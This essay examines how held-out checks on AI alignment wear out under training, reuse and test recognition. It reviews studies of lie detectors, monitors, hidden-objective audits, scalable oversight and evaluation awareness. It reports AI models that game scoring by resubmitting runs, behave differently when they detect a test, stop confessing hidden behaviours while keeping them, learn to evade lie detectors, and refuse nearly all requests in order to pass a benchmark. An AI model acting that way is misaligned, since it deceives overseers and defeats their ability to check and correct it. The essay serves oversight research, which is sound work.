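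In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defends research on training that uses what happens inside a model. He argues that some things developers want, such as a model that doesn't act well only because it knows someone is watching, are easier to specify from its internals than from its behaviour. He sees no principled reason to accept training pressure on behaviour but forbid it on internals, and thinks whether pressure on internals is acceptable depends on facts nobody has established yet.

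Nanda thinks the strongest concern is the loss of a held-out test, and he answers it in three ways. First, gradient descent usually takes the easiest route, so a detector need not be unbeatable if behaving well is easier than evading it. Second, whether developers still have a check after training depends on how they use the detector. If they train the model against a fixed *probe* (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity), they can probably train a new one afterwards and use it as a check. If they retrain the probe every hundred steps, the model may end up with internals that no probe can read. Third, he doesn't yet trust any lie detector based on internals, so the test his critics want to protect may not be worth much today.

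Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda that it is essential to have some detector left over. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing further to check. Schoen also expects companies to assume that a useful technique is harmless until someone proves otherwise. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many different checks, and that breaking one doesn't necessarily break the others.

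Both accept that a measure loses value as a check once developers train on it, but they disagree about how many good checks would remain. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* starts from the same premise and argues that developers should train on some measures and hold back others, chosen so that their failures overlap as little as possible with those of the training measures. If at least one held-back measure can detect most of the misbehaviour that the training measures miss, developers have a good chance of noticing it before release.

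The essay's author also thinks that penalizing each detected instance of a fault invites concealment. The author would rather developers have an AI judge describe the fault in general terms and then train the model on a principle drawn from that description. In the manager's case, the principle might be to include evidence against the option the reader favours. The check still influences the model, but training is less likely to produce a one-sided report that the check misses. The author presents this approach as a best guess, not a tested result.

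### How reuse wears out a held-out check

Developers can weaken a check without using it as a reward. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment while a model trains, and using them in decisions such as whether to continue a training run or change it. These decisions favour models that show fewer signs, and some of those models will show fewer because their misalignment is harder to see.

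Ordinary repairs can also weaken a check, though few engineers would describe a quick fix for a failed test as training on the test. Suppose MacDermott's developer discards most failing models but patches one in ten of them until it passes, without making it any more aligned. The chance that the released model is aligned then falls from 50 to about 35 percent. If the developer patches half of the failures, the chance falls to 16 percent, which is most of the way from 50 percent down to 10.

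Every verdict that influences the next attempt also leaks information about the particular tasks in the test. A pass or a fail carries at most one bit. After *k* such verdicts, a developer following a fixed plan could have arrived at any of 2ᵏ models, and some of those will suit the test's tasks by luck. If the test has *n* tasks, a standard worst-case bound puts the final model's measured score within

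√((ln 40 + k ln 2) / 2n)

of its true score with 95 percent confidence. With 1,000 tasks, this margin is 4.3 percentage points for a model that the developer chose without looking at the test. It grows to 7.3 points after 10 verdicts and 19 points after 100. An exact score leaks more than a pass or a fail, because it also shows how near the model came.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed how large the effect can be in *The reusable holdout* (2015). They generated data with random labels, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the labels in both the training data and the held-out data, then built a classifier from 500 of them. Its accuracy on the held-out data was 63 percent, but its true accuracy was 50 percent.

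Their remedy puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data. For each question, it compares the answer from the training data with the answer from the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. In the same experiment, this kept the estimate close to the true 50 percent. Analysts can ask a great many questions this way, as long as the two answers disagree on only a limited number of them.

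In practice, reuse has often done less damage than the worst case allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one collection and by 11 to 14 on the other. But the classifiers kept nearly the same order, and an improvement on the old test corresponded to a somewhat larger one on the new test. If years of reuse had mainly taught researchers the quirks of the old photographs, the latest improvements should have shrunk or vanished on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images.

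This is reassuring about only one of the ways reuse can weaken a check. In image classification, each photograph has a correct label, so the main danger in reusing a test set is fitting the classifier to those particular photographs, which a new set would reveal. A check on misread goals can also miss a whole category of mistakes. If the manager's colleague never opens spreadsheets, and developers revise the assistant forty times in response to what the colleague finds, most of the mistakes left will be in spreadsheets, and giving the same colleague a new batch of reports would not expose them.

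### Automated researchers and three sets of tests

A study from August 2026 shows what heavy optimization does to tests at different distances from it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and made-up claims. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers used three sets of tests:

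- *Optimized tests.* The agents tried to raise the score on three to five benchmarks for each fault. They knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the questions.
- *A held-out test.* The agents didn't know which benchmark this was. The researchers used it to choose one of the leading methods for closer study.
- *A final audit.* In an audit called Petri, one AI model invents situations meant to bring out the fault, and an AI judge grades the resulting conversation. The researchers selected nothing by its results.

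Chen and colleagues measured progress as the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On the tests used for optimization, the best methods closed from 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking. For each of the ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. In the final audit, the chosen methods beat the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

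The number of optimized tests seems to have mattered a great deal. The researchers repeated the search for *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, with only one benchmark to optimize. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the agents had not optimized, it closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9 percent).

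They then ran three teams on *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, and gave each team a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed between 24 and 79 percent of the gap on its own benchmark. Each team's winning method produced almost no change, on average, on the tests that the team had not optimized for. Many of the rejected methods had scored well on the benchmark being optimized by making the model refuse nearly everything, and a separate test for excessive refusal caught them. One left the model answering only 6 percent of harmless requests, when the researchers required at least 58 percent.

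Leaderboard scores also became less informative towards the top. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from across the leaderboard, with higher audit scores indicating worse behaviour. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom 8.1, one from the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The middle method was much better than the bottom one, but the audit detected no further improvement at the top. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern. Because they audited only four methods for each of the two faults, the researchers treat the flattening as an open question. It would be expected if the optimized score distinguishes bad methods from decent ones but no longer separates decent ones from excellent ones.

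The agents sometimes exploited chance in the scoring. The researchers' monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, 26 of which involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. Honest searching has a milder form of the same problem. Each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so its score on the optimized tests probably includes some luck, which is a good reason to trust the held-out test and the audit more.

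In later experiments on larger models, the researchers let the agents optimize the Petri audit itself, so its scores were no longer the independent evidence of success they had been in the main study. On one of these models, the highest-scoring version closed far more of the gap than the eventual winner, but the researchers rejected it because it had become too reluctant to answer harmless requests.

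### Different data, different instruments and different blind spots

The tests in this study varied in how far they were from what the agents optimized, and what a held-out check can detect depends on that distance.

The smallest separation is *different data*. For power seeking, the agents optimized some games from a benchmark, and the held-out test used unseen games from the same benchmark. This tests whether a method works only on the examples used to develop it. In the manager's case, different data would mean ratings from other managers, or ratings of other reports. Like the split ratings described earlier, these catch an assistant that has adapted to one manager's quirks, but not a one-sided report that most managers would like.

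A *different instrument* measures the same thing in another way. Petri's invented conversations share no format with the benchmarks, so a trick that works only on multiple-choice questions should fail there. A developer who had trained on a reward model could build a second one, or replace the stars with a questionnaire. This would expose an assistant that had learned to exploit a quirk of the first reward model, such as a tendency to score long answers too highly. But if the questionnaire still measures managers' satisfaction, managers who haven't seen the forecast will still rate the report highly.

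Only a judge with different blind spots helps against pleasing misinference. The manager's colleague can notice the missing forecast because, unlike the manager, the colleague reads the project files. The judge can be a person, a program or another AI, but an AI auditor that reads only the conversation would see as little of the folder as the manager did.

Even a separate judge can be less useful than it first appears. In the earlier example of the 1,000 tasks, the assistant began with 150 displeasing misreadings and 50 pleasing ones. Suppose the colleague would catch 110 of the displeasing ones, which tend to be obvious, and 10 of the pleasing ones. In a trial before training, the colleague would catch 120 of the 200 misreadings, or 60 percent. Training on the manager's approval then leaves only the pleasing misreadings, so the colleague's catch rate falls to 20 percent, even though nobody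 trained on the colleague's verdicts and the colleague is as careful as before.

Developers should therefore measure how well a held-out check finds the errors that approval misses, because its performance on errors in general is a poor guide to this. Two checks that each miss half of the misreadings will together miss a quarter if their failures are independent, but half if they miss the same ones. Even the federal school tests that exposed the inflated gains in Texas could have missed a weakness that the state test also missed.

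### Models that recognize a test

A held-out check can lose value even if it is never trained on or reused. If a model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave differently than it does in normal use.

Newer models mention more often that they might be in a test. In behavioural audits, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 10 to 15 percent of the time, compared with 1 to 3 percent for earlier models, according to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, concludes more broadly from pre-release tests that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of them are weakening faster than the institute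 had expected.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes the test less informative only if it changes what the model does. In the earlier example, 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones pass the test. If misaligned models recognize the test half the time, and then behave well enough to pass as often as aligned ones, half of them pass overall and the likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 1.8. If they recognized it every time, the ratio would be 1, and a pass would not help distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. Counts of how often models mention a test don't show that any model changes its behavior, because a model can suspect a test and behave as it would have anyway.

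Some experiments find that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it, which suggests that tests make models look better than they are.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respected warnings while they worked. They compared a safety test with roughly similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though they mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real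 ones.

Hsu and Arnesen's suggested explanation is that the models were trying to give the evaluators what they wanted but often misread what that was. In attempts where the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected the warning 61.3 percent of the time. When it instead supposed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would make ignoring the warning look right, it respected the warning only 22.8 percent of the time. The researchers caution that six models are a small sample and that the test cases match real cases only approximately.

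According to OpenAI, models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so it could still help to rank models even though it misjudged how often each one respected warnings. The photograph results were similar, in that the scores fell but the order stayed the same.

Counting how often models mention a test probably understates how often they recognize one. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* also reports that Anthropic's Mythos model recognized tests and adjusted its behaviour with no trace in its written reasoning. The testing company Apollo Research found test awareness so common in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business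 Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now bases some of its scenarios on real internal transcripts. OpenAI found that models can recognize even simulations built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. Later models may also recognize tests that earlier models mistook for real use, so developers have to keep building new tests that haven't been used in training.

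Suspecting a test can change what an assistant reports even if it isn't hiding anything. If the manager's assistant suspects that a request is a test, it may guess that the testers are looking for omissions and put the forecast on the first page. When a manager who sounds keen later makes a real request, it may leave the forecast out. The colleague who picks finished reports at random avoids this problem, as long as the assistant can't tell while writing a report whether the colleague will read it.

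## Which held-out checks can detect a misread goal

The colleague who reads finished reports is useful only when he objects to a report that the manager likes. Likewise, every other check is useful only if it rejects work that pleases the principal when the AI has misread the goal.

After training in the 1,000-task example, the principal approved 955 results, 100 of which rested on a misreading. Suppose a second check objects to 60 of those 100 and to 5 percent of the 855 sound results, or about 43. Then 58 percent of its objections are correct, and the share of misreadings among results that pass both checks falls from 10.5 to 4.7 percent. Even a carefully done check would leave that share at 10.5 percent if it objected to 5 percent of both groups.

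### Ratings after the outcome is known

The manager rated the report before acting on it. *RLHS* tests whether it helps to delay the rating, using a simulated shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, where only the chatbot can see the products' features. A customer with a requirement, such as an 8K screen, asks questions, decides whether to buy and rates the chatbot. The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after the customer learned how the purchase turned out. In training, a larger language model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings, because real consequences take time and can hurt people.

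The researchers scored each customer's choice at −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the average score below zero, so customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and the average score.

Two hundred people then tried the chatbots, each with a requirement for the product. After everyone gave a first rating, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

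| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the customer's choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got similar first ratings, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. Hindsight therefore passes the test here, since it exposed mistakes that had pleased people. For the chatbot trained on hindsight, first ratings also correlated with the quality of the customer's choice. The researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot, but with about 100 people per chatbot they could have missed a weak one.

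People who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not tell in hindsight whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good product. Similarly, a manager who cancels a sound project after reading a one-sided report against it may never learn that the project was sound.

Simulated outcomes are much easier to get than real ones, but they depend on the information available to the simulator. In the shop, it could look up both the requirement and the product's features. *RLHS* argues that even an inaccurate simulation helps, as long as its predictions aren't based on what the chatbot told the customer, because the chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes. To catch the misread goal behind the manager's report, a simulator would have to read the project folder, predict weak demand from the forecast and show the manager that prediction. A simulator that read only the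 report would predict success. If it were also built on the assumption that the manager wanted the project defended, it might simulate a manager who was still content after demand turned out to be weak.

Real outcomes don't depend on anyone's assumptions about the manager, but the firm might wait a year for them and lose its investment in the meantime. Developers can get some of both benefits by training on simulated hindsight and keeping real hindsight as a check, as the study did with its 200 participants. If they also train on real hindsight, errors that people never recognize will remain.

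### Experts who check non-experts' supervision

A judge who knows more than the people supervising a model can check its work without waiting for the consequences. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called *sandwiching*, in which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less expert group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, including anything they have written. The experts judge the results only at the end. The experiment imitates a future in which nobody can fully check an AI's work, while still letting researchers find out whether the supervision succeeded.

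*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version with answer keys in place of experts. Participants could question an unreliable AI model before answering. On specialized exam questions, people alone got 57 percent right, the model at its best got 66 percent, and people using the model got 75 percent. On questions about a long story that participants had only five minutes to consult, the figures were 49, 67 and 77 percent.

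The answer keys also revealed mistakes that the participants had been sure about. When their pooled answers reached 99 percent confidence, the highest on the scale, they were right only 81 percent of the time on the exam questions and 88 percent on the story questions. These results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one person from each group who did far better unaided than the rest. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which the full design would not allow. This feedback could have taught them which ways of questioning the model worked.

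Later results are less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. After consulting a model, people got 71 percent right, but the model alone got 75 percent, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Showing them the model's arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong but did not improve accuracy overall. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

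Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues and found that, on the exam questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the original success may therefore have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything its supervisors know.

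These studies are part of *scalable oversight*, a field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

It isn't obvious how to apply sandwiching when the question is what the principal wants. Researchers can ask a doctor to check medical advice, but the best authority on what the manager wanted is the manager, whom the report misled. The colleague knows the files better and can point out the missing forecast, but can't tell whether leaving it out was a mistake. A colleague who marked the report down anyway would be judging it by a personal view of what the manager ought to want.

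The firm can get around this by having the colleague tell the manager what the report left out and the manager say whether it matters. The manager is then giving approval again, but with more information. Checking each report this way takes the colleague's time, and sandwiching is meant to save expert time. If developers also train on the experts' verdicts, they can no longer tell how well the non-experts would have managed alone, and the model may learn whatever the experts tend to overlook.

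### Goals written down in advance

Like the participants in the experiment proposed earlier, the manager could write down the goal before seeing any report: "I have to decide whether to go ahead. A report that hides a good reason to stop is no use to me." Without seeing this note, the assistant states how it read the request, for example as asking for the case for the project. Somebody then compares the two and can see the mismatch before anyone opens the folder. The note stays the same however much the manager later likes the report.

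In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) used recorded goals to measure how well AI systems understood requests for websites. They had language models write a detailed list of requirements for each of 37 real websites and treated each list as what a user wanted. A simulated user who knew the list then made a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The AI being tested wrote its own requirements document, and another AI counted how many of the user's requirements the document met.

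With GPT-5, the document met 48 percent of the requirements when the AI asked no questions and 50 percent after an open-ended conversation. It met 67 percent when the AI divided the project into parts and asked multiple-choice or ranking questions about each one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share fell from 46 percent with no questions to 36 percent after an open-ended conversation. The researchers also hired one person to try the question-based method on ten cases, and the documents became more accurate as the person answered more questions.

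In Zhou and colleagues' study, even the best method with GPT-5 missed a third of what the user wanted. The researchers did not ask whether users were satisfied with the documents, so the study does not show how many of the missing requirements would have gone undetected if approval were the only check. Some requirements were missed because no short request could convey them.

They then trained a smaller model to ask better questions, rewarding it only when the simulated user seldom answered "don't care". The average share of requirements met rose from 58.0 to 60.9 percent on the two parts of the document they used in training, but fell from 50.0 to 48.7 percent on the three parts they left out. That drop is small and may be chance, and scores on those three parts rose slightly when GPT-5 wrote the documents. But developers who watched only the reward would have missed any real decline.

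Adding the comparison with recorded requirements to the reward worked better. Scores on the three parts left out of the reward then rose to 51.8 percent, and from 60.6 to 64.0 percent when GPT-5 wrote the documents. Because the reward covered only part of each recorded goal, the rest could still serve as a check.

Under the "don't care" reward, a manager who likes the project might answer "don't care" when asked whether the report should cover evidence against the project. Training would then discourage a question that could have exposed the misreading, while an assistant that never raised the subject would lose no reward. If training instead rewards a match between the assistant's stated reading and the manager's note, the assistant could learn to describe its reading so vaguely that it fits almost any note, or to state the right reading and still write the one-sided report. Whoever compares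 the reading with the note should therefore also read the finished report.

Writing a note takes a few minutes, but people can't list everything they want. The manager didn't know the forecast existed, so couldn't have asked for it by name. If the manager's own goal was vague, the note will be vague too, and a mismatch will prove little.

Testers can avoid relying on principals' notes by planting cases whose goal they already know. For example, they can invent a manager who sincerely wants advice, have that manager praise the project, put a weak forecast in the project folder, and check whether the assistant's report mentions it. Such tests estimate how often the assistant goes wrong in similar cases, which approval can't do, but they don't show which real reports are wrong.

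In the earlier example, one assistant misread 50 goals in 1,000 and another misread 100, yet their approval rates were almost equal. In 400 planted cases, the first would misread about 20 and the second about 40. A firm that used 30 as the cutoff would identify either one correctly at least 95 percent of the time, provided that the planted cases resembled real work and the assistants didn't recognize them. If developers trained an assistant on the planted cases, it might learn to look for weak forecasts in project folders without learning to look for other unwelcome evidence. The testers would then need new cases with a different kind of omission.

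### Audits for hidden objectives

An audit examines what a model tends to do across many situations, so its result doesn't depend on whether any particular user was pleased. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models and to conceal that aim, then asked four teams who didn't know about the aim to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. The paper contrasts this with another exercise, in which auditors who could only send models messages and read the replies failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

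People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, and skilled auditors are scarce. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a test that an AI auditor can take repeatedly. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or deferring to users who are wrong. An AI agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right.

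The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 percent with its best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts. Tools that read the models' internal activity helped with some models but were less effective overall than the best prompt-only tools. The model that defers to mistaken users is the closest to the manager's assistant. The agent found that behaviour in 17 of 64 audits with ordinary conversation, and in 41 with summaries of test conversations from Petri, the automated audit described earlier.

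The audit became less effective when the researchers trained the models to resist it. They first got the models to confess, then trained them to stop while continuing to reinforce the hidden behaviour. The models confessed much less often but kept behaving as before. The agent's success rate, averaged over its tools, ranged from 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 percent on the hardest, which the researchers trained with explicit penalties for confessing. The two groups also differed in how they acquired their behaviours, so the penalties don't explain the whole gap. Developers who penalized a model for what it admitted in an audit would normally also be trying to remove the behaviour, but fewer admissions would not reliably show that they had succeeded.

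An audit is unlikely to find a single misread request, because if the manager's assistant usually reads requests well but misjudged this one, it has no hidden objective to discover. An audit could find a habit of writing one-sided reports for enthusiastic managers. In *AuditBench*, the agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion through conversation because the models showed them in ordinary answers. But to find the assistant's habit, an auditor would have to think of placing unwelcome evidence in the files and recognize what it meant if the report left that evidence out. The agent sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. When one model grew increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, for instance, the agent took this for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour.

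### Lie detectors and monitors

A detector that reads a model's internal activity doesn't need a dissatisfied user either. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies what happens when developers use one to help collect training data. In the study, low-cost labellers prefer lies they don't notice. A lie detector, trained on a small set of answers that trusted reviewers had checked, sends suspicious answers to those reviewers. The researchers simulated both groups, giving an undetected lie a reward of 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. They used about 65,000 pairs of true and deceptive answers. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI whether anything has gone wrong, and only one of the two answers mentions the incident in the logs.

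By those rewards, a model that lied at random would do worse than an honest one if the detector caught more than a third of its lies. Training does not leave lies random, however. With a detector that caught 57 percent of the lies in the original data, 93 percent of one trained model's answers were lies. With a detector that caught 95 percent, 8 percent were. Cundy and Gleave found three conditions that favoured honesty:

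- The detector caught most lies, preferably more than 90 percent.
- The model learned from a fixed set of answers instead of generating and scoring new ones during training. Deception then stayed below 25 percent at realistic detection rates.
- Training strongly penalized departures from a trusted, honest starting model.

They also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to find out whether the model has adapted to the detector.

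In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at the same organization, FAR.AI, extended the tests to larger models, using a range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. With detectors that caught 99 percent of the lies in the training data, undetected deception after training fell from 34 percent for the smallest Llama model to 14 percent for the largest. The drop is encouraging, but 14 percent is still far more than the detectors' 1 percent miss rate would suggest.

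The number of false alarms depends on whether the detector's training examples resemble the answers it has to judge. A detector trained on the same kind of data caught 90 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 0.3 percent of a Llama model's honest answers. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7 to 14 percent, so trusted reviewers would have to read up to 1,400 of every 10,000 honest answers instead of 30. For a Qwen model, detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged at least 43 percent. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that developers could reject flagged answers without having anyone review them, but only if false alarms were rare.

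Other monitors look for flattery or cheating. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained a small model to answer patients who suggested their own diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned full reward for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and half for agreeing with a mistaken patient, and it learned to agree with patients too often. Penalizing the model whenever a monitor of its internal activity flagged a problem did not reduce this excessive agreement. An improved design lowered the rate by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a monitor, with slightly less accurate answers. An improved version with an AI judge that read the answers lowered it by 23.2 points, with no loss of accuracy.

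A monitor's accuracy before training did little to predict how well it would work during training. In a programming task, simulated monitors that made random mistakes often did better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, because random mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn. Heavier penalties suppressed more cheating but also increased the model's incentive to adapt to the monitor.

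Held-out monitors also became less accurate in the experiment. In three training runs, the accuracy of the judge that supplied the penalties fell by 43 percent. The accuracy of three other AI judges, which had played no part in the training, fell by 30 to 34 percent on the same answers. Wong and colleagues suggest that the judges or their instructions may have been too weak. If the result holds for stronger judges, developers can't assume that another company's model will have different blind spots.

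Monitors can also miss kinds of error they weren't trained on. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained monitors on some kinds of bad behaviour and tested them on seven others, including extreme sycophancy. The monitors caught 39 percent on average. Adding a second detector that flagged anything unlike the training data raised this to 45 percent. That detector might not help with the manager's report, which looks like any other favourable business report.

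Even a perfect lie detector would pass that report, because every sentence in it is true. Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if the earlier conversation directly contradicts it. Because the assistant is sincere, there may be no sign of dishonesty inside the model either. A detector of misreadings would need labelled examples, which developers would have to get from another check, such as recorded goals.

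The assistant's written reasoning may be more useful, because a sincere assistant has no motive to hide how it read the request. It might write, "The manager is keen on this project, so I should make the case for it." A reader who knew that the manager wanted advice would see the mistake immediately, but one who didn't might find the inference sensible. Developers would also have to be careful about penalizing such sentences, because Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalizing a model's written reasoning sometimes made it less revealing without stopping the bad behaviour.

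### The five checks compared

| Check | What it can see that approval misses | What ruins it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in hindsight | Choices that turn out badly after a good first impression | Consequences that nobody notices, or a simulation that shares the AI's misreading |
| Better-informed judges | Omissions and errors in the work | Judges who trust the AI too much, or who don't know what the principal wanted |
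| Goals recorded beforehand | A difference between the principal's goal and the AI's reading of it | Vague notes or vague readings, or an AI that recognizes planted cases |
| Audits for hidden objectives | Habits that appear across many tasks | Training the model not to reveal them, or auditors who don't look in the right place |
| Lie detectors and monitors | Lies and other faults that the detector has learned to recognize | Sincere mistakes, unfamiliar data, or heavy training against an imperfect detector |

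The most promising way to check the report itself is to combine recorded goals with a better-informed judge. The manager records the goal of each request in a sealed note, and the colleague who reads every tenth report opens the note along with the project files. The colleague learns from the note that the manager wanted advice, which the colleague could not have known otherwise, and finds the forecast in the files, which the manager could not have mentioned. With both, the colleague can tell that a five-star report rests on a misreading.
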